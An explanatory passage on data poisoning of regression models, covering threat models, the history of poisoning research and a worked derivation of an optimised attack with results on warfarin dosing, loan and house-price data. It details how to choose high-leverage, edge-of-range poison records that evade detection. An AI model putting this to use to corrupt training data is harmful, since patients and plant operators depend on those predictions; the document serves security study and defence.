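# Data poisoning attacks on regression models

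## Regression models, poisoned training data and threat models

A regression model predicts a number, such as the right dose of a drug or the purity of a chemical. Like other machine-learning models, it learns from past examples, so anyone who can tamper with those examples can change its predictions. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

Chemical plants, for example, use regression models to estimate product quality. Instruments in a refinery or polymer plant report temperature, pressure, flow and level almost continuously, but measuring quality usually requires someone to draw a sample and analyse it. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, report that this usually happens once per eight-hour shift or once a day. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) gives an interval of 30 minutes, and notes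 that a plant can easily make off-specification product between measurements. Engineers therefore fit a model, called a soft sensor, that estimates quality from the instrument readings. They typically delete records that look like outliers, try a linear model first, and use a more complicated one only if that fails. If the estimates agree with laboratory results, the soft sensor goes into a control loop, where equipment adjusts the process based on its output.

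The estimates then drift. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) blames ageing sensors, new feedstock, maintenance work and changes of control policy. Engineers respond by retraining the model on recent data, and that gives an attacker an opening. Suppose a plant retrains on the last 90 days, with one laboratory sample per shift. That makes 270 records. Someone who falsifies 27 laboratory values has corrupted a tenth of the training data, and the new model may misjudge later batches whose own readings are perfectly honest. (According to Lawrence and colleagues, a more popular remedy than retraining is to shift the model's output towards the laboratory data. False laboratory values would spoil that too.)

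In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) list aircraft-engine monitoring, drug development, predictive maintenance and industrial quality control among the critical uses of regression. They note that little research has examined how robust regression is to poisoning.

### The model and its loss

Each training example, or record, has features, which are the inputs, and a target, which is the number to predict. In the plant, the features are the instrument readings and the target is the laboratory value. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, so its prediction for features $x$ is $w^\top x + b$. The residual is the difference between a record's target and the model's prediction. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals.

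Least squares picks the weights and the constant that make the MSE on the training records as small as possible. Ridge regression does the same but adds a penalty for large weights. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write a general loss, which for ridge regression becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(w,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^\top x_i+b-y_i\right)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

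Here $n$ is the number of records, $y_i$ is the target of record $i$, and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes the penalty and gives ordinary least squares. A larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero, which discourages the model from fitting noise. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide the sum of squared errors by $2n$ instead of $n$. This doesn't change the fitted model when there is no penalty, but otherwise it doubles the penalty relative to the error term for a given $\lambda$. They set $\lambda$ to zero in their experiments because their tuning procedure chose a penalty too small to matter.

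The squaring is what makes least squares easy to push around. One record with a residual of 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred records with residuals of 1, so the fit bends a long way to accommodate it. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, give the exact effect of adding one record $(x_0, y_0)$ to a clean training set:

$$\hat\beta=\beta_0+\frac{A\,x_0\,(y_0-x_0^\top\beta_0)}{1+x_0^\top A\,x_0},\qquad A=(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

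$\beta_0$ contains the coefficients fitted to the clean data, $\hat\beta$ contains the coefficients after the new record is added, and $X$ contains the clean records' features. The bracket in the numerator is the new record's residual under the clean model. The rest of the fraction depends only on features and captures the record's leverage, which is how strongly the record can pull the fit because its features are unusual.

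A toy case shows how much leverage matters. A model with one coefficient and no constant is fitted to 100 clean records whose single feature is always 1. Adding a record with a feature of 1 and a residual of 10 relative to the clean model moves the coefficient by about 0.1. If the added record has a feature of 10 and the same residual, the coefficient moves by 0.5, about five times as much.

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, while a regression model predicts a value on a continuous scale. Logistic regression, despite its name, is a classifier. An attacker who mislabels a picture for a classifier can only swap one class for another, such as dog for parrot, but one who falsifies a viscosity reading for a regression model can choose any value in the plausible range, including one only slightly off. A regression model's errors also vary in size, so evaluating it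 requires measuring how far off its predictions are, not just counting mistakes.

### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens afterwards, when someone feeds altered inputs to the finished model. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) illustrates evasion with two houses that are identical except for their distance from the nearest railway station. A surveyor's model values the house 1 km away at £500,000 and the house 4 km away at considerably less, so the owner of the more distant house lies about the distance. The lie changes only that owner's valuation and leaves the model unchanged.

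The owner, or more plausibly an estate agent with many clients, could slip false sales into the data the surveyor uses to train the next model. This is poisoning, and it can distort the valuations of people who answer every question truthfully.

The housing example also shows that, in both kinds of attack, false data must be plausible enough to avoid detection. An owner who wanted the highest possible valuation would claim to live next door to the station, but the surveyor would spot the lie at once. A smaller lie would raise the valuation less but be more likely to go unnoticed. Benfield and colleagues model this constraint, which many poisoning studies have left out, by requiring the false data to stay similar to the true data.

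### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Readers need this information to interpret the level of damage a paper reports.

An indiscriminate attack aims to worsen predictions in general until the model is useless. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an availability attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A targeted attack aims to change predictions only for chosen inputs, such as one grade of polymer, while the estimates for every other grade stay accurate. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when an input carries a trigger chosen by the attacker. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, give the example of an image classifier that labels anything with a yellow sticker as a parrot.

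A backdoored regression model outputs a wrong number, where a backdoored classifier would output a wrong class. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a neural network that performs well on ordinary inputs but returns the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (2021) demonstrates a backdoor in a network that prices financial options. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, because someone has to add the trigger to those inputs.

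Indiscriminate and targeted attacks are harder to separate for linear regression than these definitions suggest. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that a targeted attack on a linear model also affects inputs the attacker did not target. The model uses one set of weights for all inputs, so raising the prediction at one point generally changes the predictions at others. An attacker could avoid this if the chosen inputs happened to have some feature that the others lacked.

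The direction of the prediction errors also matters. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, use the blood thinner warfarin as their main example. Too high a dose leads to bleeding and too low a dose to clotting, and an attacker might well care which. Most studies nevertheless score an attack by the mean squared error (MSE), which loses the sign of the errors by squaring them, so two attacks with the same MSE could harm patients in opposite ways.

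Some attackers may care about a model's coefficients rather than its predictions. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to change a single coefficient, because people read coefficients as evidence about the world. Shrinking a large coefficient makes its variable look irrelevant, and flipping the sign can make a factor that raises the outcome seem to lower it. In their harder version of the problem, the attacker also keeps the other coefficients as close as possible to their old values. For a scientist who fits a regression to interpret it, this could be worse than a general loss of accuracy, which tends to show up in testing.

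Terms for how much the attacker knows are used inconsistently. In a full-knowledge, or white-box, attack, the attacker knows the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. Jagielski and colleagues also include the fitted weights. In a limited-knowledge attack, the attacker lacks some of this information. Jagielski and colleagues' limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the training set, and collects similar data as a substitute. Müller and colleagues' attacker doesn't even know what kind of regression model the victim uses, and has only a smaller substitute dataset and the range of believable target values. Both papers call these limited-knowledge attackers "black-box". NIST uses that term for an attacker with minimal or no knowledge, who may be able to query the model, and would put Jagielski and colleagues' attacker in an intermediate "gray-box"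 group.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call their setting "limited knowledge" because the attacker doesn't know which defence the victim has installed, even though the attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and the training objective. By the definition in Jagielski and colleagues' paper, this is a full-knowledge attack. It is not adaptive, because an adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in use. Since papers use these labels differently, it is safer to check what the attacker knows than to rely on the label.

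Few real attackers will have full knowledge of the system they target. According to NIST, the reason to study those who do is to test a system against the worst case. The results are more useful for testing a defence than for predicting what an outsider could achieve.

An attacker's capability depends on which parts of a record they can change and whether they add records or alter existing ones. An attacker may control targets only, features only, or both. In the plant, a dishonest laboratory analyst controls targets, a tampered thermometer corrupts a feature, and someone with write access to the database can change both. Müller and colleagues' attack needs control of targets only. It keeps the features of real substitute records and moves each target to the far end of the permitted range. The range is limited because an absurd value, such as their example of a room temperature of −400 degrees,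 would reveal the attack.

In Li and colleagues' formula, an attacker who controls the target sets a point's residual, and one who controls the features sets its leverage. Changing the features usually changes the residual too, because a correct target becomes wrong when paired with features from a different state of the plant. An attacker who controls both can give a large residual to a high-leverage point, where it affects the fit most.

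Li and colleagues treat an attacker who can modify existing data as more powerful than one who can only add to it. They first study an attacker who adds a single record of limited size, then one who can make one structured change to the whole table of features, a kind of change that includes rewriting one feature or deleting a record. Overwriting a record also helps the attacker by removing an honest record from the victim's data.

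### Two ways of counting poison

Studies also differ in how they state the amount of poison. Jagielski and colleagues use the ratio of poisoned records to clean ones, $\alpha = p/n$, for $p$ poisoned and $n$ clean records. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set:

$$\frac{p}{n+p}=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

If an attacker adds 25 poisoned records to 100 clean ones, the ratio of poisoned to clean records is 25%, but the poisoning rate, which is the poisoned share of all 125 training records, is 20%. If the attacker instead overwrites 25 of the 100 clean records, the rate is 25% and the ratio is one third, because only 75 clean records remain. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define their threat model in terms of inserting records, but the algorithms in their appendix replace clean ones, so the victim loses clean data as the number of poisoned records grows.

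The poisoning ratio (poisoned records relative to clean ones) and the poisoning rate (poisoned records as a share of the total) are nearly equal when small. A ratio of 2%, for example, is a rate of 1.96%. Müller and colleagues consider attacks of roughly this size. The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, so one malicious contributor could poison about 1.7% of it on average. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider an attacker who uses a shared flaw to compromise many sensors of the same make, with little extra effort per device, and who can therefore keep each false reading close to the true one. Their experiments go up to a poisoning rate of 45%, which is a ratio of 82%.

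## Why classifiers have received more study

When Müller and colleagues looked for earlier work on poisoning regression models in 2020, they found only one paper, by Jagielski and colleagues. They missed a few others, including two listed in that paper's bibliography. In 2015, Mei and Zhu poisoned several kinds of model, including linear regression. In 2016, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford attacked autoregressive models, which predict the next number in a series from the numbers before it.

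Even a corrected count would have been small, and the number has not grown much since. In January 2026 Carnerero-Cano and colleagues still called the topic little studied and cited seven papers on it.

Poisoning of classifiers has a far larger literature than poisoning of regression models. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) categorised about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences from computer vision. They cited six works on regression, in a sentence that also covers federated learning, reinforcement learning and clustering. One of the six, a defence named Sever, also appears in their table of classifier defences. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because they set out to survey vision, though they chose vision because most work on poisoning is in that field.

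Keyword counts don't settle whether classifiers have received more study than regression models. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) reports thousands of publications that mention both "poisoning attack" and "supervised learning", but supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the right answer, covers both regression and classification.

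Other surveys leave regression out on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) acknowledge several papers on regression but put them out of scope. The shorter overview by Cinà and colleagues for a general audience also covers only classification. These choices are reasonable, but someone who learns the field from its surveys will mostly learn about classifiers.

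Recent experiments still use classifiers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested three of them on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. One was logistic regression, which is a classifier despite its name. When they gave 20% of the training digits a random wrong label, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%, while a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. These figures can't be used to predict the effect on a soft sensor, where the damage from a false laboratory value depends on how far it is from the true one.

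### Spam filters came first

The best-documented explanation is historical. Cinà and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when three computer security groups found ways to mislead systems that learn to recognise malicious software or network traffic. One of these groups, Newsome and colleagues, added spurious words to worm samples so that the system would later score worms as less malicious.

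Nelson and colleagues followed in 2008 with an attack on spam filters. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, a company could flood a user with spam that contains a competitor's name. The user's filter would learn to treat the name as a sign of spam and send the competitor's genuine offers to the spam folder. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the filter learns from the email it receives and anyone can send an email.

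Jagielski and colleagues list the systems on which researchers had demonstrated poisoning by 2018: worm detection, spam filtering, detection of denial-of-service attacks, malicious PDF files, handwritten digits and sentiment analysis. Nearly all of these classify their inputs, for example as spam or not spam. Security researchers probably began with the models they already had, which were classifiers and anomaly detectors. The operators of these systems probably also expected attacks, whereas engineers who maintain regression-based soft sensors would be more likely to expect faults such as a fouled thermometer.

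Researchers then developed the mathematics of poisoning around classifiers. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues poisoned support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary. According to Ramirez and colleagues, a single poisoned record could raise the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. In the same year, by Cinà and colleagues' timeline, researchers first formulated poisoning as an optimisation problem with the victim's training nested inside it. Targeted attacks and backdoors appeared in 2017. The best-known backdoor made a traffic-sign classifier identify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign.

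Research on poisoning regression models began later than research on poisoning classifiers, and built on it. Jagielski and colleagues adapted their attack from one that Xiao and colleagues had designed for classifiers in 2015. The late start explains why there was little work on regression in 2018, but it explains less well why regression is still studied less in 2026.

Publicity may have helped keep attention on classifiers. Cinà and colleagues mention three real incidents: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive language from its users; a search engine's auto-complete; and a Google image search that extremists had seeded with mislabelled pictures. None of these involves a model that predicts a quantity.

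### When is a number wrong enough?

A classifier that labels a dog as a parrot has clearly failed, but a regression model's predictions nearly always contain some error, so an attacker has to define how large an error counts as success.

Researchers who study evasion have complained for years that attacks on regression models are hard to define. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, point out that regression has "no natural margins", meaning no boundary between classes for an attack to cross. They say this makes it hard to define an attack, its success or the right way to measure it. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) makes the same point and, as a workaround, uses the altered input that moves the prediction furthest.

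Another solution is to pick a threshold. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), an attack on a network $N$ that turns images into numbers succeeds if

$$\lVert N(\phi(x))-N(x)\rVert\ge\theta$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\phi(x)$ is the altered one, and $\theta$ is the smallest change in the output that counts. Somebody has to choose $\theta$, and the choice depends on the application. Huang, Martin and colleagues, who attacked regression models used in astronomy, measured the strength of their attacks by taking account of the physical properties of the predictions.

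In medicine, a threshold for acceptable error sometimes already exists. Following earlier clinical work, Müller and colleagues count a predicted warfarin dose as acceptable if it is within 20% of the true therapeutic dose. For a patient who needs 30 mg a week, any prediction from 24 to 36 mg is acceptable. An attack that raises the prediction from 30 to 35 mg therefore counts as harmless, while one that raises it from 35.5 to 36.5 mg counts as a success, even though the change is only a fifth as large. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of a classifier's performance, but it doesn't require researchers to agree on an error threshold.

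Provable defences for classifiers are also difficult to apply to regression. Nguyen and Raff (2018) observe in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* that these defences rely on the prediction staying the same when the input changes slightly. A picture of a dog should still be classified as a dog when a few pixels change, but the estimated value of a house should change at least a little if the house gets slightly bigger. A defence that prevented any change in the prediction would therefore damage a sound regression model.

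Their solution uses the training data to estimate how much movement is normal. For each record $i$ they find its nearest neighbour and compare the two targets. During training, they penalise the model only when a small change $\Delta$ to the input moves the prediction by more than the difference between those targets:

$$\left|f(x_i+\Delta)-f(x_i)\right|>\left|y_i-y_i^{(1)}\right|$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y_i$ is the target of record $i$ and $y_i^{(1)}$ is the target of its nearest neighbour. If the most similar house in the data sold for £10,000 more, the estimate may move by up to £10,000 without a penalty. This is a sensible defence against evasion, but it relies on the training targets, which a poisoner may have falsified.

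This difficulty carries over to poisoning less than one might expect, at least for indiscriminate attacks. Jagielski and colleagues measured the MSE on clean test data after training with and without the poison, and took the difference. MSEs are harder to compare across datasets because their units differ. An MSE for house prices is in squared pounds, for example, while one for flight times is in squared minutes. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide the MSE by the average squared target.

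When an attack targets chosen inputs, success is again harder to define for regression than for classification. For backdoored classifiers, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that end up in the attacker's class. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* replaces it with an attack error, the average distance between the model's outputs on triggered inputs and the output the attacker wanted. An error of zero means total success, but there is no obvious cutoff between success and failure. The lack of a cutoff is a documented obstacle for evasion attacks. It may also explain why poisoning of regression models has received less study, but that is an inference, and it fits targeted attacks and backdoors much better than general sabotage.

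### Benchmarks, private data and borrowed tools

The data and tools needed to poison an image classifier are readily available. Khan and Abusaqer downloaded both of their datasets through a standard software package and used 8,000 training images from each. Cinà and colleagues describe several libraries of ready-made attacks and defences, and a large database from a NIST competition in which every model is labelled as poisoned or clean. The database covers image classification, object recognition and reinforcement learning.

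Regression researchers do have a fair amount of data, though. Müller and colleagues used 26 datasets. Nguyen and Raff took five from a public repository, including simulated records of a ship's gas turbine. Gupta and colleagues used 9,568 public records from a power plant and an industrial dataset on flight arrival times with more than 2.2 million training records, about twenty times as many as the largest set in Nguyen and Raff's study. That difference gives some idea of how much data companies may hold that outsiders rarely see.

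Private data therefore can't explain why so few researchers have poisoned regression models of any kind, though it could well explain which models they chose. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite industrial uses but test their attack on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. Research on classifiers has problems too. According to Cinà and colleagues, few studies compare poisoning attacks on equal terms, and off-the-shelf implementations remain scarce.

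Regression models may have received less study partly because many of those used in industry learn from tables. Gupta and colleagues note that most industrial machine learning uses tabular data, while research on attacks concentrates on images. They knew of only one earlier evasion attack on tabular data by an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and it targeted classifiers. A preference for images could therefore leave many regression models understudied even if researchers were equally interested in regression and classification.

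A lack of methods is another possible explanation, but not a very strong one. Müller and colleagues suggest that nobody had poisoned nonlinear regression models, such as neural networks, because the attack by Xiao and colleagues works only on linear ones. This is the only explanation here that comes from people who poison regression models, and they offer it tentatively. But in 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues published an optimisation method that could poison neural-network classifiers. Müller and colleagues attacked nonlinear regression models in 2020 with a simpler method, yet Carnerero-Cano and colleagues could still describe their 2026 study as the first to analyse optimal indiscriminate attacks on neural networks that do regression. By then the optimisation method was about eight years old, and two of its inventors had worked on the 2026 study. A lack of interest or of researchers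 looks like a better explanation.

Some defences built for classifiers cannot be applied directly to regression. Some backdoor detectors, for example, try every class in turn, which is impossible when the output can be any number. Other defences can be adapted with some work. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) turns the problem of proving limits on a regression model's errors into one that existing classifier methods can solve.

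### The older literature on corrupted data

The view that regression has been studied less is open to a serious objection, because regression is one of the oldest subjects in the field if one searches for "corrupted data" instead of "poisoning". Statisticians worried about bad records in regression long before the first poisoning attacks on spam filters. Huber published his work on estimates that resist outliers in 1964, and RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data and looks for one that fits most of the records, dates from 1981. In learning theory, Kearns and Li studied learning from maliciously corrupted examples in 1993, and in 2013 Chen, Caramanis and Mannor published a method for linear regression under adversarial corruption, two years before Mei and Zhu's attack.

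Researchers may have studied poisoning of regression models less because they thought statisticians had already solved the problem. This is a guess, since none of the papers discussed here gives that reason. The experimental evidence on whether the problem had been solved is mixed.

In Müller and colleagues' warfarin experiment, a 2% poisoning rate raised the median error across seven types of model from 8.49 to 11.07. The error for one of the seven, Huber's method, which dates from the 1960s, rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. This makes sense because the attack pushes targets to an extreme, and Huber's method was built to discount the large residuals that result.

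Jagielski and colleagues found the opposite. Under their strongest attack on house-price data, the error with Huber's method was 3.28 times the error with no defence. They explain that their poisoned records resemble honest ones, so a method that looks for outliers detects few of them. Their version of Chen and colleagues' method did far worse, with an error in one case 63,087 times the undefended error. That method assumes, among other things, that features are uncorrelated, which is false for most real data. In house-price data, for instance, floor area and number of rooms probably rise together. The failure reflects that assumption more than any general weakness of robust regression, but anyone defending a model trained on real data still faces the problem.

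The theory is in one respect more general than the security literature, because a proof that covers arbitrary corruption applies to every attacker within the stated limits, including those nobody has thought of. But it usually does not describe what attackers want, what they know or what they must avoid doing to go unnoticed. It also tends to focus on how large the error in the whole fit can be, so it is of little use to the operator of a polymer plant whose estimates are wrong for one grade and right for all the others.

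Power engineers have their own literature on falsified load data. Much of it concerns false readings sent to a running system, which is closer to evasion than poisoning, but some of it covers falsified data used to train load-forecasting models.

If all of this work counts, the gap between research on classifiers and research on regression is much narrower for linear models and crude data corruption, but it stays wide for attacks with more specific goals. Jagielski and colleagues studied only indiscriminate attacks and left targeted ones for future work. Eight years later, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues knew of no earlier attack on regression that had adequately modelled the risk of detection, although researchers had been hiding poisoned data from the owners of image classifiers for years.

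## How an attacker with full knowledge finds the most damaging records

An attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm can calculate what a false record will do before inserting it. For one record and ordinary least squares, the formula from Li and colleagues already gives the answer. With the leverage written as a separate number $h$, the fitted parameters change by

$$\Delta\beta=\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x\,e}{1+h},\qquad h=x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x$$

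Here $x$ contains the new record's features and $X$ the clean records' features, each with an extra 1 for the intercept. The new record's residual under the clean model is $e$. Refitting moves the model's prediction at $x$ a fraction $h/(1+h)$ of the way towards the false target, so a record with $h=1$ moves it halfway.

Suppose the clean data are five records with features −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each target is half the feature. Least squares fits them perfectly, with a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 0. An attacker then adds a record with a feature of 2 and a target of −1, or (2, −1) for short. The clean model predicts 1 there, so the residual is −2. For these data $X^\top X$ has 10 in the slope's place, 5 in the constant's place and zeros elsewhere, which gives $h=4/10+1/5=0.6$ and

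$$\Delta\text{slope}=\frac{(2/10)(-2)}{1.6}=-0.25,\qquad \Delta\text{constant}=\frac{(1/5)(-2)}{1.6}=-0.25$$

The slope falls to 0.25, the constant falls to −0.25, and the MSE on the five clean records rises from 0 to 0.1875.

A record at (0, −1) does much less damage. It sits at the centre of the data, so the slope stays at 0.5 while the constant falls by 1/6, and the MSE on the clean records is about 0.028. Part of the difference comes from the smaller residual, which is −1 instead of −2. The rest comes from leverage, since even a record at (0, −2), which has the same residual as (2, −1), would raise the MSE only to 0.111.

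The same algebra gives the increase in MSE on $n$ clean training records:

$$\frac{e^2}{n}\cdot\frac{h}{(1+h)^2}$$

Doubling the residual therefore quadruples the damage. Increasing the leverage $h$ also increases the damage, but only until $h$ reaches 1. When a training set has many more records than features, $h$ is usually far below 1, so an attacker will nearly always want more leverage.

An attacker who adds several false records has to consider how they interact. A second copy of (2, −1) slightly more than doubles the MSE, from 0.1875 to 0.397. Pairing (2, −1) with its mirror image (−2, 1) gives 0.395. An attacker can compare a few such combinations by hand, but one adding 50 false records with 100 features each must choose 5,000 feature values and 50 targets, and the best choice for each depends on all the others.

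### Putting the training inside the attack

Jagielski and colleagues write the general problem as two optimisations, one inside the other:

$$\max_{D_p}\ \mathcal W(D',\theta_p)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta_p\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\theta)$$

$D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned records and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the victim fits a model to both the clean and the poisoned records. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $D_p$ to maximise the resulting model's loss $\mathcal W$ on some clean data $D'$. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation because the outer problem depends on the solution to the inner one. The attack becomes targeted if the attacker computes $\mathcal W$ only on chosen inputs.

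The attacker solves the problem by climbing: nudge a false record in whichever direction raises $\mathcal W$ fastest, retrain, and repeat. Finding that direction takes some work, because the record affects $\mathcal W$ only through the trained parameters. For a poisoned record with features $x_c$, the chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal W=\left(\nabla_{x_c}\theta\right)^\top\nabla_\theta\mathcal W$$

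The factor on the right, the effect of the parameters on the loss, is simple to compute. For the effect of the record on the parameters, Jagielski and colleagues use a trick from earlier attacks on classifiers. At the end of training, the slope of the training loss with respect to the parameters is zero. When the attacker nudges a record, the parameters must shift by just enough to make that slope zero again, which means that

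$$\nabla_{x_c}\theta^\top=-\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\right)\left(\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal L\right)^{-1}$$

The first bracket is how much the nudge changes the slope of the training loss, and the inverse matrix converts that change into a shift in the parameters. For least squares, the matrix of second derivatives is a multiple of $X^\top X$ computed on the poisoned training set, so this formula is closely related to the one-record formula. In the toy data, lowering the false target from −1 to −1.1 lowers the fitted slope and constant by a further 0.0125 each.

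The full attack works through the poisoned records one at a time. For each record, the attacker computes the gradient, searches along it for a good step, moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the limit, and refits the model. The attacker repeats this until a full pass through the records changes $\mathcal W$ by less than 0.00001. The search can stop at a local maximum rather than the global one, so the result depends on the starting point.

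The standard starting point for attacks on classifiers was to copy random training records and flip their labels. Jagielski and colleagues adapted this to numeric targets. They scaled every feature and target to lie between 0 and 1, copied random training records, and replaced each target $y$ with either $1-y$ or $1-y$ rounded to 0 or 1, so a target of 0.3 became 0.7 or 1. They also tried many ways of choosing the starting features, but to their surprise, none did much better than random choice.

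The larger change is that Jagielski and colleagues also compute a gradient for the target and adjust it together with the features. In the classifier attacks, the label stayed fixed after the initial flip.

Jagielski and colleagues also let the attacker measure success on either the clean training records or a separate validation set. Xiao and colleagues had used the clean training records in the classifier attack that Jagielski and colleagues adapted. With those records, the attacker doesn't need to collect more data.

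### Why good poison lies near the edge

If the features stay fixed, the most damaging target for a least-squares or ridge model is either the lowest or the highest value the attacker can use. The model's parameters change in direct proportion to any change in a poisoned target, so the MSE on clean data is an upward-curving parabola in that target. Over an interval, such a parabola is highest at one of the two ends.

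Following the gradients gives the same result. Jagielski and colleagues show that each step moves a poisoned target further in the direction the poison has already shifted the model's prediction, until the target reaches the limit. The features also move away from the regression line and in the direction the line has been shifting. The paper's gradient formula treats the clean and poisoned feature tables as interchangeable at one point, so it gets the size of the gradient wrong. For the toy record at (2, −1), it gives −0.3, while the exact value is −0.1875.

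There is no such proof for features. If the toy attacker keeps the target at −1 and can choose any feature value, the damage peaks when the feature is about 12, six times the largest clean value, and then declines slightly because a record that far out mostly flattens the line. Jagielski and colleagues confine the attacker to the range of the clean data, where the most damaging toy records are the corners (2, −1) and (−2, 1). They noticed that their most effective records also lay near corners, and used this pattern to design StatP, a much faster attack that needs less knowledge.

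An engineer may also check values at the edge of the range first. Jagielski and colleagues did not account for this risk of detection in their objective, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later added a term for it.

### What the attack did to loans, houses and warfarin doses

Jagielski and colleagues attacked four linear models: ordinary least squares, ridge regression, LASSO and elastic net. LASSO penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and elastic net mixes the ridge and LASSO penalties. They used three datasets to predict warfarin doses, interest rates on loans from a lending website, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each dataset, used a third for training, and averaged the results over five runs. They varied the poisoning rate from 4% to 20%.

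In the best case for the attacker, the MSE was 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. Also at best, it was 6.83 times the MSE that the adapted classifier attack achieved. The second figure comes from LASSO on the house data, and the gain on loans was far smaller. These are the test errors for LASSO at a poisoning rate of 20%:

| Starting target | Attacker adjusts | Attacker measures success on | MSE, loans | MSE, houses |
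|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ (adapted classifier attack) | features | training data | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| $1-y$, rounded | features | training data | 0.033 | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | features and target | training data | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| $1-y$, rounded | features and target | training data | 0.032 | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | features and target | validation data | not reported | 0.369 |
| $1-y$, rounded | features and target | validation data | 0.0376 | not reported |

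Jagielski and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that much of their success came from adjusting the target along with the features. When the attacker measured success on the training data, adjusting the target as well made almost no difference. The parabola argument predicts this if the targets start at 0 or 1, since they are already at an end of the range. Rounding the starting targets alone more than tripled the error on houses. The big jump, to 0.369, came when the attacker both adjusted the targets and switched to validation data. There is no result for validation data with fixed targets, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

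The house data may also be unusually easy to attack. After Jagielski and colleagues turned categories into numerical columns, each house had 275 features, but the training set had only about 467 records, a third of 1,400. With so few records per feature, many records will have high leverage. A model can also fit its training data closely but predict poorly on new houses, which would explain why validation data guided the attacker better.

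The poisoned model's MSE of 0.369 is very bad on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing 0.5 for every house would give an MSE of at most 0.25, because no guess could be off by more than 0.5. Any owner who tested the model on a few trusted records would see that something had gone wrong.

On the loan data, the best attack produced an MSE of 0.0376, 39% higher than the 0.027 from the adapted classifier attack. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a straight line fit the loan data poorly even before poisoning. The clean model's error was already high, and because the honest records were widely scattered, poisoned records could not stand as far apart from them.

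They also converted the health results into doses. At a 20% poisoning rate, half of the patients had their predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 139% with LASSO and 151% with ridge regression. For a tenth of patients, the change was at least 359% with LASSO and 460% with ridge. (The paper's text gives 359% as the maximum, but its table gives 460%.) A dose cannot fall by more than 100% without becoming negative, so changes of this size are either overdoses or impossible negative doses. A 139% increase would raise the median dose of 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. At an 8% poisoning rate, half of the patients still had their doses changed by about 75%.

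A test on classifying PDF files as malicious or harmless suggests that the new attack's advantage comes from the continuous target in regression. In classification, every label is already 0 or 1, so the new attack should have no advantage. It did about as well as the adapted classifier attack, as Jagielski and colleagues had expected.

The same check exposed a weakness in the optimised attacks. StatP, which uses no gradients, beat both of them by 40% on ridge regression, and beat the best optimised attack by 11% on LASSO with the loan data. An attack that had found the most damaging records could not do worse than a cruder one under the same limits, at least on the data used for the optimisation, so the gradient search must sometimes stop well short of the maximum damage.

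### Later attacks on linear models

One response was to change what the attacker maximises. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, compute the loss on the clean and poisoned records together, where Jagielski and colleagues use clean records only. Their objective is

$$E=\left|\frac{L(D_o\cup D_p)}{L(D_o)}-\frac{n_o+n_p}{n_o}\right|$$

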